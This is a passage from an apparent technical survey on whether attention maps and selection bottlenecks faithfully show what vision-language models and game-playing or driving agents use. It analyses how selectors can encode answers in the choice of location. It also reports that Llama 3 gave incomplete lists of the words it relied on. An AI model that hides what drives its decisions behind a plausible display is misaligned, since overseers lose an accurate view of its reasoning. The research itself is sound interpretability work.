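Masking can also underestimate how much a model uses a region. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing without Looking* that answers can stay the same when the visual evidence is degraded. A model that used the picture before may guess from the wording of the question once the evidence is gone. A large effect from masking a region shows that it contains something the model needs, but a small effect is hard to interpret.

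### Ordinary attention against other maps

*AnswerMap* (2026) compares ordinary attention with several other kinds of map, including a new one that requires no access to the model's internals. The method cuts a picture into horizontal and vertical bands and shows the model each band on its own. It asks whether the thing in question is in the band and records the probability of "yes". If $p_i^{\text{row}}$ is this probability for row $i$ and $p_j^{\text{col}}$ is the probability for column $j$, the score of the cell where they cross is

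$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

Suppose a truck is in the top right of a picture. If the probability of a truck is 0.9 for the top row, 0.8 for the right-hand column and 0.1 for every other row and column, the top-right cell scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the top-left cell scores 0.09. An eight-by-eight map takes 16 questions, one for each row and column. If there are trucks in two diagonally opposite corners, the map also gives high scores to the two empty corners.

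The first test checked whether each map was bright where the model pointed when asked to locate an object. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the cell the model pointed to outranked a random cell 82% to 85% of the time in the new maps, but only 38% of the time in an attention map from the best of the model's 36 layers. That is below the 50% expected by chance, apparently because much of the attention went to sinks. In the second test, the researchers covered the eight highest-scoring of 64 cells and counted how often a previously correct answer changed. They used questions about text in pictures from TextVQA and questions about objects and their relations from GQA.

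| Cells covered according to | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| A gradient-based method | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention in the best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random choice | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On TextVQA, covering the attended cells changed more than twice as many answers as covering random ones, so attention contained some information about which cells mattered. On GQA, attention was no better than random choice. The gradient-based method also used the model's internal quantities but did far better on both datasets, so the problem is with attention weights in particular.

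These tests are less conclusive about AnswerMap. It asks the model what it recognises in an isolated strip, which may differ from what the model used when it answered from the whole picture. A map that only located the object in the question would tend to pass both tests, just as an object detector would pass the masking test on V\* Bench. AnswerMap's advantage over covering one cell at a time also nearly disappeared in the three larger or different models, where the two methods changed almost the same share of TextVQA answers, although AnswerMap needed a quarter as many queries.

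### What separates good maps from bad ones

Attention did better in one of the larger models, Qwen3-VL-8B, where the cell the model pointed to outranked a random cell 63% of the time, compared with 38% in the 4B version. Results for attention maps in one model are therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same family. Faithfulness also varies between inputs, as Song, Wang and colleagues argue in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (2026). According to *AnswerMap*, they found that in many cases no attended region was necessary on its own.

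Attention maps can mislead when they include attention that has little to do with the question. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) examined attention in four vision-language models on 1,800 picture-question pairs and found that a disproportionate share went to patches along the border of the picture. Averaging over all heads and layers includes this attention in the map, where it can hide the few heads that attend to the parts of the picture relevant to the question.

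Choosing heads by their effect on the answer seems to help. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, estimate how much the score of a word would fall if a head could no longer attend to certain image patches. For a set of patches $R$, the estimate is

$$\Delta(R) \approx \frac{\sum_{j\in R} A_j\,(G_j-\bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j}$$

where $A_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $G_j$ is how much the word's score would rise per unit of extra weight there. $\bar G$ is the average of $G_j$ over all tokens, weighted by attention. The denominator accounts for the softmax, which redistributes the blocked weight among the other tokens.

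Suppose a head puts weight 0.5 on a sheep, 0.3 on grass and 0.2 on the text. If their values of $G_j$ for the word "sheep" are 4, 1 and 1, the weighted average is 2.5, and blocking the sheep would lower the word's score by about 0.5 × (4 − 2.5) / 0.5 = 1.5. If all three values were 2.5, the attention heatmap would be identical, but blocking the sheep would change nothing because the other tokens would supply the same support.

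For the word "sheep" in one caption, this method kept 71 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads. Across six models, blocking the heads it chose affected the predicted words more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria. Its maps also located objects better than those from existing methods in most comparisons. But Wahba and colleagues draw these maps from the chosen heads' gradients, not their attention weights, so this doesn't show that the weights alone would make a good map.

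An attention map can miss evidence if it covers only one word of the answer. In one experiment, when a model wrote "a horse", its map for the word "a" already highlighted the horse. Someone who inspects only the map for "horse" may therefore miss information that the model had taken in one word earlier.

Other experiments confirm that small groups of heads can be important for locating objects in a picture. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, identified heads that models need to locate the object a prompt refers to. When they disabled these heads, the model's attention moved away from the object, and the model drew a box in the wrong place. When they disabled the same heads in a question-answering task, the model gave fluent answers that did not match the picture. For these heads, attention to an object is good evidence that the model is using it.

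*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes an even stronger case, in which a model had to read a letter from the right part of a picture. The researchers found 32 heads that retrieve the letter just before the model answers. They then blocked all access to the picture except through these heads and one earlier position in the text. The model still gave its original answer 95.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% when random heads had access instead. When the 32 heads received the image content of a different picture, the model answered with that picture's letter 93.7% of the time.

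But when the researchers blocked only these heads from attending to the picture, 88.2% of answers stayed the same, because the model had a second route to the letter. When they blocked both routes, only 2.6% stayed the same. A tester who erased only the heads' attention to the picture would have concluded that this attention hardly mattered, even though the heads could supply the answer almost by themselves. Serrano and Smith's erasures of single weights could mislead in the same way.

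## How the choice of where to look can carry the answer

Attention weights don't limit what the rest of a network receives, which is one reason maps of them can mislead. Some designers therefore replace the weights with a hard selection. One network, the selector, reads the whole input and picks a few patches or words. A second network, the predictor, receives only those and gives the answer. This selection is the visible attention, and the design seems to shut out everything else. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the appeal as "certification of exclusion", meaning that nothing outside the selection can contribute to the prediction.

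That guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector processes the whole input, and the predictor receives both the locations the selector chose and their contents. If engineers train the two networks together, the selector can compute the answer itself and encode it in its choice of locations.

Suppose a driving network divides its camera image into 16 patches, and a selector passes one of them to a predictor. The selector could learn to pick a patch of sky in the top left corner when the car should brake, and one in the top right corner when it should drive on. The predictor would only have to check which corner the patch came from. The car would drive well, but a passenger shown the selected patch would see only sky. This would mislead the passenger, because the sky's appearance doesn't affect the decision, and the patch omits the traffic light or whatever else the selector used. Training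 could still produce such a code, because it rewards accuracy and small selections, and the code provides both.

### How many bits a choice can carry

A choice among $N$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 N$ bits of information. Picking one patch of 16 can therefore carry up to $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Naming one of ten classes takes only $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, so the choice of patch can name the class even if every patch is blank. If the selector picks $k$ patches out of $n$, the limit is

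$$\text{capacity} = \log_2 \binom{n}{k}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of different sets of $k$ patches.

| Places available | Places selected | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 4 | 10.8 |
| 196 | 10 | 54.0 |
| 784 | 1 | 9.6 |

The choice of four patches out of 16 is enough to identify one of a thousand classes, which takes 9.97 bits. Selecting fewer patches doesn't do much to prevent this kind of signaling. Going from two patches to one halves the number of pixels the predictor sees but still leaves 4 bits of capacity. It may even make a code more likely, because one patch often doesn't contain enough evidence to answer the question without one.

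These figures are upper limits, and a selector that nearly always picks the same few patches conveys much less. Selection also carries information when it works as intended. If the selector picks the patch with the pedestrian, that choice gives the predictor the pedestrian's location, which a driving system needs. The calculation shows only that the pixels could be irrelevant. Some agents pass only the positions of selected patches to their controller, so the choice of place is the intended channel. The coordinates in a model's request for a crop can carry information in the same way.

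The problem also arises outside images. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) analyses a selector that decides which labelled examples another model will learn from. Its proof has to account for how much information the selector's choice can encode about the unselected labels, although the paper sets up the problem so that this amount is negligible.

### Masks that give away the class

Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, trained a selector at Google to mark each pixel of an image as visible or hidden. If $X$ is the image, $M$ the mask, $X \odot M$ the masked image and $Y$ the class, the training aimed to minimise

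$$\beta\, I(X \odot M;\, X) \;-\; I(X \odot M;\, Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The first term penalises showing a lot of the image, at a price set by $\beta$, and the second rewards showing what identifies the class.

The paper points out a flaw in this objective. With two classes, the selector can hide the whole image for one class and show a few pixels of plain background for the other. The classifier can then tell the class from the mask alone, and both terms of the objective are close to their best possible values.

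Zhmoginov and colleagues produced this failure by adding four solid rectangles to pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4. The rectangles contained no information about the digit, but the selector could show them with little penalty. It mostly showed parts of the rectangles and often avoided the digit altogether, yet the classifier was right about 99% of the time. The researchers then opened extra windows at random places in the masks. Although this only added visible pixels, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits.

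Part of that fall may have occurred because the altered masks were unfamiliar to the classifier. After some further training on them, its accuracy reached at least 70.3% on every digit. But it still did much worse than a pair of networks trained with random windows from the start. In that pair, the selector mainly showed the digits, and accuracy stayed above 93% on every digit even with the extra windows. Training with random windows, called mask randomisation, works because it makes a code that depends on exactly which pixels are visible unreliable, while the pixels of the digit remain useful.

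Mask randomisation adds noise to the code but doesn't remove it. Suppose the selector picks one patch of 16, and training also reveals one of the other 15 at random. With ten equally likely classes and one patch standing for each, the extra patch stands for a wrong class 9 times in 15. The predictor then has to guess between two classes, so the code gives the right answer 70% of the time. With only two answers, such as braking and driving on, the extra patch stands for the wrong answer only 1 time in 15, and the code is still right 97% of the time. Tasks with fewer possible answers therefore need more randomisation to disrupt the code.

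A mask can also reflect the class without being an arbitrary code. Another experiment involved counting the digits in photographs of house numbers. Some selectors hid the digits and showed their surroundings, so the shape of the hidden area revealed the count. The size of the mask alone predicted the count correctly 59% of the time, only 3 percentage points less often than the trained classifier, which saw the masked picture. Longer numbers take up more room, so the mask is related to the evidence even though it hides the digits. Randomisation nearly always moved the selection onto the digits.

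Zhmoginov and colleagues also tried rewarding only the information that the visible pixels add once the mask is known, $I(X \odot M; Y \mid M)$. In principle, this gives no credit for a code in the mask. This reward worked on the digits with added rectangles, but failed when the task was to detect whether a picture contained an added rectangle. The selector hid most of the centre of every picture and slightly varied how much of it remained visible. The masks looked almost the same for both classes, but the classifier could use the average brightness of the visible pixels to identify the class nearly every time.

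### A digit from a single pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, report the most extreme case. They used L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together, on images of all ten handwritten digits. The selector could pass only one of an image's 784 pixels to the predictor, which named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, but its location can carry up to 9.6 bits.

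They also prove that joint training leads to this. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many places as classes, and training penalizes each selected place, then the best solution never selects more than one place. Real training doesn't always find that solution, but it moves towards it.

Jethani and colleagues proposed a test called EVAL-X to detect such codes. They train a separate evaluator on images in which each pixel is visible with probability one half. These random masks contain no information about the digit, so the evaluator has to learn from the visible pixels rather than from a code. They then give it the pixels the selector chose. If it predicts the digit much less accurately than the selector's own predictor, the selection was probably a code.

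| Method | Training of predictor | Accuracy with own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | With selector | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | With selector | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | With selector | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Separately | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X drops almost to chance. Some of the drop may occur because the evaluator trained on images with about 392 visible pixels and had never seen a nearly empty one. That doesn't make L2X's display any more trustworthy, since no evaluator could recognise a digit from the brightness of one pixel.

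The drop also occurred on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time. Their ranking mainly shows that REAL-X's selections are plausible, while the EVAL-X scores show that the selected pixels contain usable evidence.

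### Punctuation as a signal

A selector for text can also signal the label through the words it selects, which are called a rationale. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can happen. The selector might pick the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, or a comma for one and a full stop for the other. Such a rationale is short and predicts the label perfectly, but doesn't show why the review is positive or negative.

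In their experiments on beer reviews, they told the selector which label a classifier had predicted from the full text and let it pass 10% of the words to the predictor. This raised the predictor's accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% of a classifier that read everything. But the share of selected words in passages people had marked as relevant fell from 86% to 68%. Judging the system by accuracy alone would therefore have favored the version whose selected words were less relevant.

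To fix this, Yu and colleagues add a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out of the rationale. The selector is rewarded when this network does badly, so it has to include the informative words in the rationale. The share of relevant words rose again to 86%, and accuracy was 86.2%. On a harder set of reviews, before the third network was added, the leftover words predicted the label 85.8% of the time, against 87.1% for the full text, which means the selector had left out nearly all the evidence. Adding the third network during training lowered that figure to 73.6%.

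This ensures that the evidence is displayed, but the predictor still doesn't have to use it. A selector could send "cloudy" and "pretty gross" along with a comma, and the predictor could still base its prediction on the comma.

Liu and colleagues argue that such codes may start when a meaningless pattern happens to turn up more often in the selections for one label. The predictor learns to respond to the pattern, and training then rewards the selector for choosing it more often. To support this, they trained a predictor on a randomly selected tenth of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews, while a predictor trained on full texts reached about 58% on the same fragments.

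The experiment is weaker evidence for a shared code than it seems. The selector was not rewarded for accuracy, so training did not encourage it to signal anything. The predictor may have memorised individual reviews, since it did much worse on reviews it hadn't seen. The experiment does show that a predictor can do well in training when given fragments with little relevant content.

Their remedy changes the predictor instead of the selector. An attacking network searches each review for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If a full stop has come to mean "positive", the attacker can easily find one in a negative review. Training then teaches the predictor to give both labels equal probability whenever it receives the attacker's selection, so it stops treating a full stop as a sign of a positive review.

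### When the selected content is relevant too

A selection can leak information even when everything in it is relevant. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers these cases too. Let $e(x)$ be the set of places the selector picks for input $x$. The selection is encoding if, for some set of places $v$ with contents $a$,

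$$P(Y \mid x_v = a,\; e(x) = v) \;\neq\; P(Y \mid x_v = a)$$

Someone who already knows what those places contain learns more about the answer from seeing that the selector chose them.

One example has three inputs, $A$, $B$ and a switch, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the switch is on, the answer equals $A$ 90% of the time, and when it is off, the answer equals $B$ 90% of the time. The selector shows only $A$ when the switch is on and only $B$ when it is off. If $A$ is 1 and the switch setting is unknown, the probability that the answer is 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 (switch on) and 0.5 (switch off). But if the selector shows that $A$ is 1, the switch must be on, so the probability is 0.9. The selector shows the relevant input but not the switch, which determines which input is relevant.

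Jethani and colleagues describe a medical example involving troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart damage. For a patient with chest pain, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of dying if the troponin level is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be better if the level is normal. A system could use the troponin level to choose between the two, then show doctors only the chosen image without revealing how it chose.

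Blanks can carry the same information. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. The selector can blank out the temperature on every warm day and show it on every cold one. The predictor can then infer warm weather from a blank, while the display suggests that temperature didn't matter on those days.

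Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations written by Meta's language model Llama 3. They gave it short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked it to judge the opinion of the film and list all the words it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Llama 3 had not been trained jointly with a predictor, so joint training isn't the only cause of encoding. The model may simply have left words out of its list.

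### Training the predictor separately

REAL-X, the method that did best under EVAL-X, trains its predictor on random selections, just as the evaluator is trained. The selector then has to find places that help this predictor. An arbitrary code is useless because the predictor never learned to decode it. If a driving network's predictor had been trained on random patches, a patch of sky in the top left corner would not help it predict braking.

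Separate training doesn't prevent the selector from concealing a switch. In the example with three inputs, a separately trained predictor that receives $A$ or $B$ does best by repeating it. The predictor is right 90% of the time if the selector uses the switch to choose between them, but only 70% of the time if the selector always shows $A$, so encoding the switch still improves accuracy. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one place, it concealed the switch in at least 80% of simulated cases. It did so every time in a test with pictures of cats and dogs, where a colour determined which of two animals counted.

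This seems to contradict Jethani and colleagues, who found that REAL-X selected the switch in 100% of cases on three artificial datasets, compared with 24% to 62% for L2X. The results probably differ because of the limit on how many places REAL-X could select. In their tests, it could select as many as it needed, with a small penalty for each, so it could show both the switch and the evidence. Under a limit of one place, it had to leave something out. A designer who sets a tight limit to keep the display very simple may therefore bring the leak back.

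When used as a test, EVAL-X has the same weakness. In the cat and dog experiment, it scored the selections that concealed the colour higher than honest selections that always showed the same patch. Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for the information that the choice of places adds. STRIPE-X ranked the selections correctly, but estimating that information requires another trained model, and a bad estimate can penalise an honest display.

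A selector can also predict the label first and then pick words that support it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a system that predicts a film review's label from the full text, then shows the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words, the EVAL-X evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model, and with 100 words the gap nearly vanished. Because the words do support the label, testing them with a separately trained evaluator does not reveal a problem. But the system chose them using only the label and a list of word frequencies, so they would be the same whatever had led the model to its prediction.

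Choosing evidence this way can make an answer look more certain than it is. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. If the display leaves out "denies", the patient appears to have chest pain, and the apparent chance rises to 80%.

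A separately trained predictor is also hard to build in practice because it has to handle any selection, and even 16 patches allow 65,536 of them. Ellinson and colleagues therefore went back to training the two networks together, but replaced unselected values with random draws from the data instead of blanks. If the replacements looked exactly like real content, the predictor couldn't tell which places the selector had chosen, so the selection could no longer encode the answer.

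The method draws each replacement value independently, so it may not fit its surroundings. The researchers argue that a predictor would need to learn how all the values normally go together before it could exploit this, and they found no leakage even in strongly correlated data. Leakage may be harder to prevent in photographs, where a random patch of sky in the middle of a road is easy to spot. A predictor that can spot the replacements can identify which patches are real.

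### Position that leaks from the architecture

Another possible defence is to pass on the contents of the selected patches without their coordinates. In a transformer, this may not be enough. Most open language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The attention score between positions $m$ and $n$ is then

$$\langle R(m)\,q,\; R(n)\,k \rangle = q^{\top} R(n-m)\, k$$

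where $R$ is the rotation. Only the distance $n-m$ appears on the right, so the formula seems to rule out any knowledge of absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found that models with this encoding pick it up anyway, and traced it to two sources.

The first source is the causal mask. In a decoder, a transformer that writes text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The softmax therefore divides attention among more tokens at later positions. Suppose a head gives every token the same score, and the first token has a value of 1 while all the others have 0. At position 4, each token gets a weight of 1/4, so the head outputs 1/4. At position 16, it outputs 1/16. Later layers can read the position from this number, although none of the scores depended on position.

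The second source is the first token. It can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer is the same whatever text follows. Llama and Mistral models put the same start marker before every text, which gives all later positions a fixed reference point.

Ruscio and colleagues measured the leak by predicting attention scores from relative distance alone, then calculating how much more of the variation absolute position explained. When they reran the models without the causal mask, so that every token could attend to every other, 35% of the leak remained in a Llama model, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen. In the Llama model without the mask, they also replaced the start marker's input vector with that of a random token. This removed 40% of the remaining leak at the first five positions, but they couldn't trace the other 60%.

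The two sources are not as separate as they appear in these figures. The network computes its attention scores before the softmax, so the mask can affect a layer's scores only through the outputs of earlier layers. Those outputs travel in the residual stream, which is also how the first token's influence spreads. The models were trained with the mask, so removing it puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that the split is approximate, and they don't show that the leak changes what a model writes.

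Absolute position explained only 1.4% to 1.8% of the variation in scores when averaged over 256 positions, but it explained 25% to 31% at the first five positions and about 7% at the next seven. A list of 16 patches would lie almost entirely where the leak is strongest. If the patches enter in grid order and hidden ones keep their slots as blanks, a patch's position in the list gives its position in the picture. The experiments used Wikipedia text, so they don't test how well a model could read a code from image patches this way. They do show that using relative encoding doesn't guarantee that a predictor lacks information about absolute position.

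### Named concepts in place of places

Concept bottlenecks can fail in the same way. These networks first score concepts that people have named, such as "red light", "pedestrian" and "wet road", and then decide from the scores alone. An observer reads the scores instead of a map. But if engineers train both stages together for accuracy, the first stage can put other information into the scores. For example, it might score "pedestrian" at 0.91 when the car ahead is braking and 0.93 when it isn't. The observer would read both scores as "there is a pedestrian", while the second stage could use the difference to decide how hard to brake.

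A yes-or-no concept can carry at most 1 bit, but a score between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01 has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.66 bits. Even if the scores are rounded to yes or no, twelve concepts can together carry 12 bits, far more than is needed to identify one of ten classes. A concept's name therefore doesn't guarantee what its score means unless training also ties the score to the concept. Training the first stage separately on human labels does this, and it means the first stage is no longer rewarded for using the scores as a code. Even then, a score of 0.6 instead of 0.9 may reflect fog or distance, and the second stage can learn to infer the weather from it.

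## Agents built to act through an attention bottleneck

Designers have built game players, driving systems and robots around attention bottlenecks. In the strictest designs, the controller (the part that chooses actions) receives image information only through an attention stage. The attention map then covers everything the controller takes from the current image, unlike an ordinary transformer's map. It can still mislead if information has moved between parts of the image before the attention stage, or if the controller has other inputs.

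### An Atari agent with a single view of the screen

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an agent of this type at DeepMind and trained it on 57 Atari games. Its vision core turns each 210-by-160-pixel screen into a 27-by-20 grid of cells. Two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole screen, extract features, and a recurrent layer combines these with what it stored one step earlier. Each cell gets a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120. The agent attaches a fixed 64-number code for the cell's location to both.

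The controller is another recurrent network. The agent computes four queries from the controller's memory, each with 8 numbers for matching content and 64 for matching location. One query might pick out enemies wherever they are, and another might pick out whatever is directly ahead of the player. For each query, the agent applies a softmax over all 540 cells to get attention weights, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the cells' values. The four sums are the controller's only view of the screen. They hold 480 numbers describing content, compared with 64,800 in the full grid.

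This bottleneck did not make the agent worse at the games overall. On a scale where a human player scores 100%, it did better than two agents without a bottleneck:

| Agent | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| With attention bottleneck | 407.1% | 1,649.0% |
| Without bottleneck or memory | 284.5% | 1,479.5% |
| Without bottleneck, with memory | 45.0% | 1,222.0% |

The agent without memory is the fairer comparison, because the agent with memory scored close to zero in many games that the simpler agent played well. Results also varied a lot between games. In Tennis, for example, the bottleneck agent scored 0.7% and the agent without memory scored 307.4%.

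Mott and colleagues argue that building attention into the agent gives "more assurance that attended regions are indeed the cause" of its actions than other methods of analysis do. They also concede that the attention maps may not fully explain those actions.

Some of the evidence supports the claim. In the game Seaquest, the researchers pasted a picture of a fish into the agent's view, at a time and place where fish never appear. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot didn't destroy the pasted fish, so the agent turned back and fired again. Because the researchers changed the input themselves, this shows that an object the agent attended to affected what it did. But it is one example, and it doesn't test whether objects outside the bright areas of the attention map also affect actions.

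The attention maps can also reveal cues that a test covering parts of the picture would miss. In Space Invaders, the agent attends to a point on either side of its ship and dodges when a bullet crosses one of them. These points are usually empty, and the agent uses the fact that no bullet is there. But covering a patch of empty black sky changes nothing, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the map is misleading.

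### Removing the small weights

Every cell has some attention weight, so the agent could in principle collect a lot of information from hundreds of cells that look black on the map. To test this, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the head's largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and let the trained agent play four games.

| Game | Score as a share of the original |
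|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pacman | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

They conclude that performance held up and that the agent mostly uses the bright regions. All four results are consistent with no change in performance. But each comes from 15 runs per setting, and the margins of error are wide enough that performance in Breakout or Ms. Pacman could have dropped by a quarter.

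The test could have detected reliance on the dim cells. Suppose one cell has a weight of 0.5 and the other 539 share the rest equally, at about 0.0009 each. The cut-off is then 0.05, so the test removes half of all the attention, and an agent that relied on the dim cells would play much worse. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the agent doesn't need them. But the test covers only the last step, in which the agent adds up the cells, so it can't show how the content got into a bright cell or what else the controller receives.

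### Routes the attention map does not show

Mott and colleagues did not measure whether information takes other routes, so what follows is an analysis of their architecture rather than a finding.

The first convolutional layer uses filters 8 pixels wide, which it moves 4 pixels at a time, and the second combines blocks of 4 by 4 of the results. Each cell therefore summarises a square 20 pixels wide, although neighbouring cells are only 8 pixels apart. The recurrent layer then updates each cell from a block of 3 by 3 cells. In the standard form of such a layer, it does this with both the new features and the stored ones, so content can move one cell further at every step. The part of an earlier frame that can affect a cell therefore has a width in pixels of

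$$w(s) = 20 + 16\,(s+1)$$

where $s$ is how many steps ago the frame appeared. For the current frame, the width is 36 pixels. For a frame nine steps old it is 180 pixels, more than the width of the screen. The agent chooses an action every four frames, so at Atari's 60 frames per second nine steps take 0.6 seconds. Within that time, a cell in the middle can receive content from either side of the screen.

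Suppose an enemy appears at the left edge while the agent attends only to its own ship, 12 cells to the right. If the recurrent layer passes 90% of the signal to the next cell at each step, 28% of it reaches the ship's cell after 12 steps. The controller can then respond to the enemy even though the attention map shows only the ship.

Training could produce such a relay, because it adjusts the agent over stretches of 50 steps, which is long enough for content to cross the whole screen. Some local spreading is very likely, since the recurrent layer is meant to track movement. There is less reason to expect relays across the screen, because the agent can attend to a distant enemy directly, and the published maps show that it often does. But it has only four queries, so in a crowded game it might benefit from cells that already summarise a wider area.

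The controller also receives inputs that don't come from the grid, including the four queries, its last action and its last reward. The queries come from its own memory, so they add nothing new about the screen, but the reward can add new information. In Breakout, a reward means that the ball has just hit a brick, so the controller can tell roughly where the ball is without attending to it. The controller can also act on its memory of something it attended to seconds earlier. The current attention map would not show this, though a recording of past maps might.

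Removing small weights wouldn't detect any of these routes. If the ship's cell already contains the enemy's signal, that cell keeps its large weight and the signal still reaches the controller. The reward, the last action and the memory don't pass through the attention weights.

Mott and colleagues also compared their attention maps with the effects of blurring parts of the picture. They let the agent play for more than 200 frames, then gave it the last frame repeatedly, with a small blur in a different place each time, and measured how much its choice of action changed. In Ms. Pacman, the places where a blur had an effect corresponded well with the attention map. One attention head matched the areas that affected the choice of action, and another matched those that affected the agent's estimate of its future score.

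This is better evidence than removing weights, because it tests whether the picture affects the decision. But they blurred only the final frame. Content from more than about 18 pixels away needs at least one more step to reach the centre of an attended cell, so anything the agent had relayed from further away was already in the grid, unblurred. A distant blur could affect the action only by attracting the agent's attention. The method would therefore give much the same result whether the agent relayed a great deal or nothing. Detecting a relay would have required blurring the same object over many consecutive frames. They also judged the match by eye.

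### Passing on positions without content

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, used a much narrower bottleneck. Their agent shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches. It scores each patch by the total attention it receives from all the patches, then selects the ten highest-scoring ones. The controller receives only the coordinates of their centres, 20 numbers in all. Selecting the top ten is not a smooth operation, so the researchers couldn't use the usual training methods and instead evolved the agent by testing many variants and favouring the best.

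The agent has only 3,667 trainable parameters. It averaged 914 points in a car-racing game, where the threshold for solving the game is 900, and 1,125 in a game of dodging fireballs, where the threshold is 750.

This design closes the main routes in the Atari agent. No recurrent layer processes the picture before the selection, so content can't drift from one patch to another. The ten highlighted patches also show exactly what the controller receives from the current frame. But an observer who sees a fireball highlighted may assume that the controller receives the fireball's image, when it receives only the position. In the fireball game, the agent also often selected a portrait of the player's character at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller used the portrait as a fixed point for estimating distances to the fireballs, in which case it didn't matter what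 the portrait showed.

The researchers also changed parts of the scene that shouldn't matter and tested the agent without retraining it. Its racing score was 866 with altered colours, 900 with black bars at the sides and 898 with a red blob on the grass. An earlier agent that compressed the whole picture fell from 901 to 166 when the bars were added. These results are useful evidence that the agent wasn't relying on information from outside the patches it selected, because large changes there made little difference to its score. They don't cover every change, however, since the agent stopped and attended to a cat when the researchers replaced the grass with YouTube videos.

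The attention display failed most clearly when random noise replaced the grass. The original agent scored −58. Agents trained from scratch with the noise selected only patches of noise, yet they scored 452 with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with 20. The controller could presumably infer from the patches' positions where the road was not. More patches would outline the road better, which fits the rising scores. To an observer, the car would seem to ignore the road. A choice of ten patches from 529 can carry up to 69 bits, which leaves ample room for information about places the agent doesn't highlight.

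A successor, *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025), divides the picture into object-like regions instead of square patches and attaches higher-level information to each. This may suit harder tasks, for which Tang and colleagues doubted that positions would be enough. It also gives an observer more to check than a list of coordinates.

### A bottleneck for other road users

In Kim and Bansal's Waymo network, information about the road layout bypasses the attention bottleneck, but information about other vehicles and pedestrians is meant to pass through it. The network can separate the two because its input is a drawing of the scene from above, with roads, traffic lights and moving objects on separate layers, instead of a camera image. If the attention map doesn't highlight a pedestrian, an observer might therefore have more reason to conclude that the network didn't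 use that information than if the map doesn't highlight a lane.

The map's locations are still imprecise. A convolutional network with a wide field of view combines information from different parts of the scene before attention is applied, so a bright cell on a stop sign may contain information about a nearby pedestrian. Kim and Bansal also designed the attention weights to depend on surrounding cells, so the network could respond to a pedestrian running towards a crossing and not just to a pedestrian.

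Their ablations, in which they removed or added one part at a time, mostly measured accuracy and how concentrated the maps were, and didn't test whether the planner relied on the bright areas. Compared with the original network, the planned paths were less accurate with ordinary attention and slightly more accurate with the bottleneck. Adding the code for location concentrated the maps further but made the paths slightly less accurate. The researchers used a separate attention stage to predict the paths of other road users, because a shared stage would have had to attend to all of them, making its map useless for explaining the car's own path.

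### Gaze that dims the rest of the picture

Robot designers have also tried to imitate human gaze. Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze on the Prize*, add a module that places a single oval spot on the picture's features. Five numbers set its position, size and tilt. The module multiplies the features by a weight that is highest at the centre of the spot and falls off smoothly:

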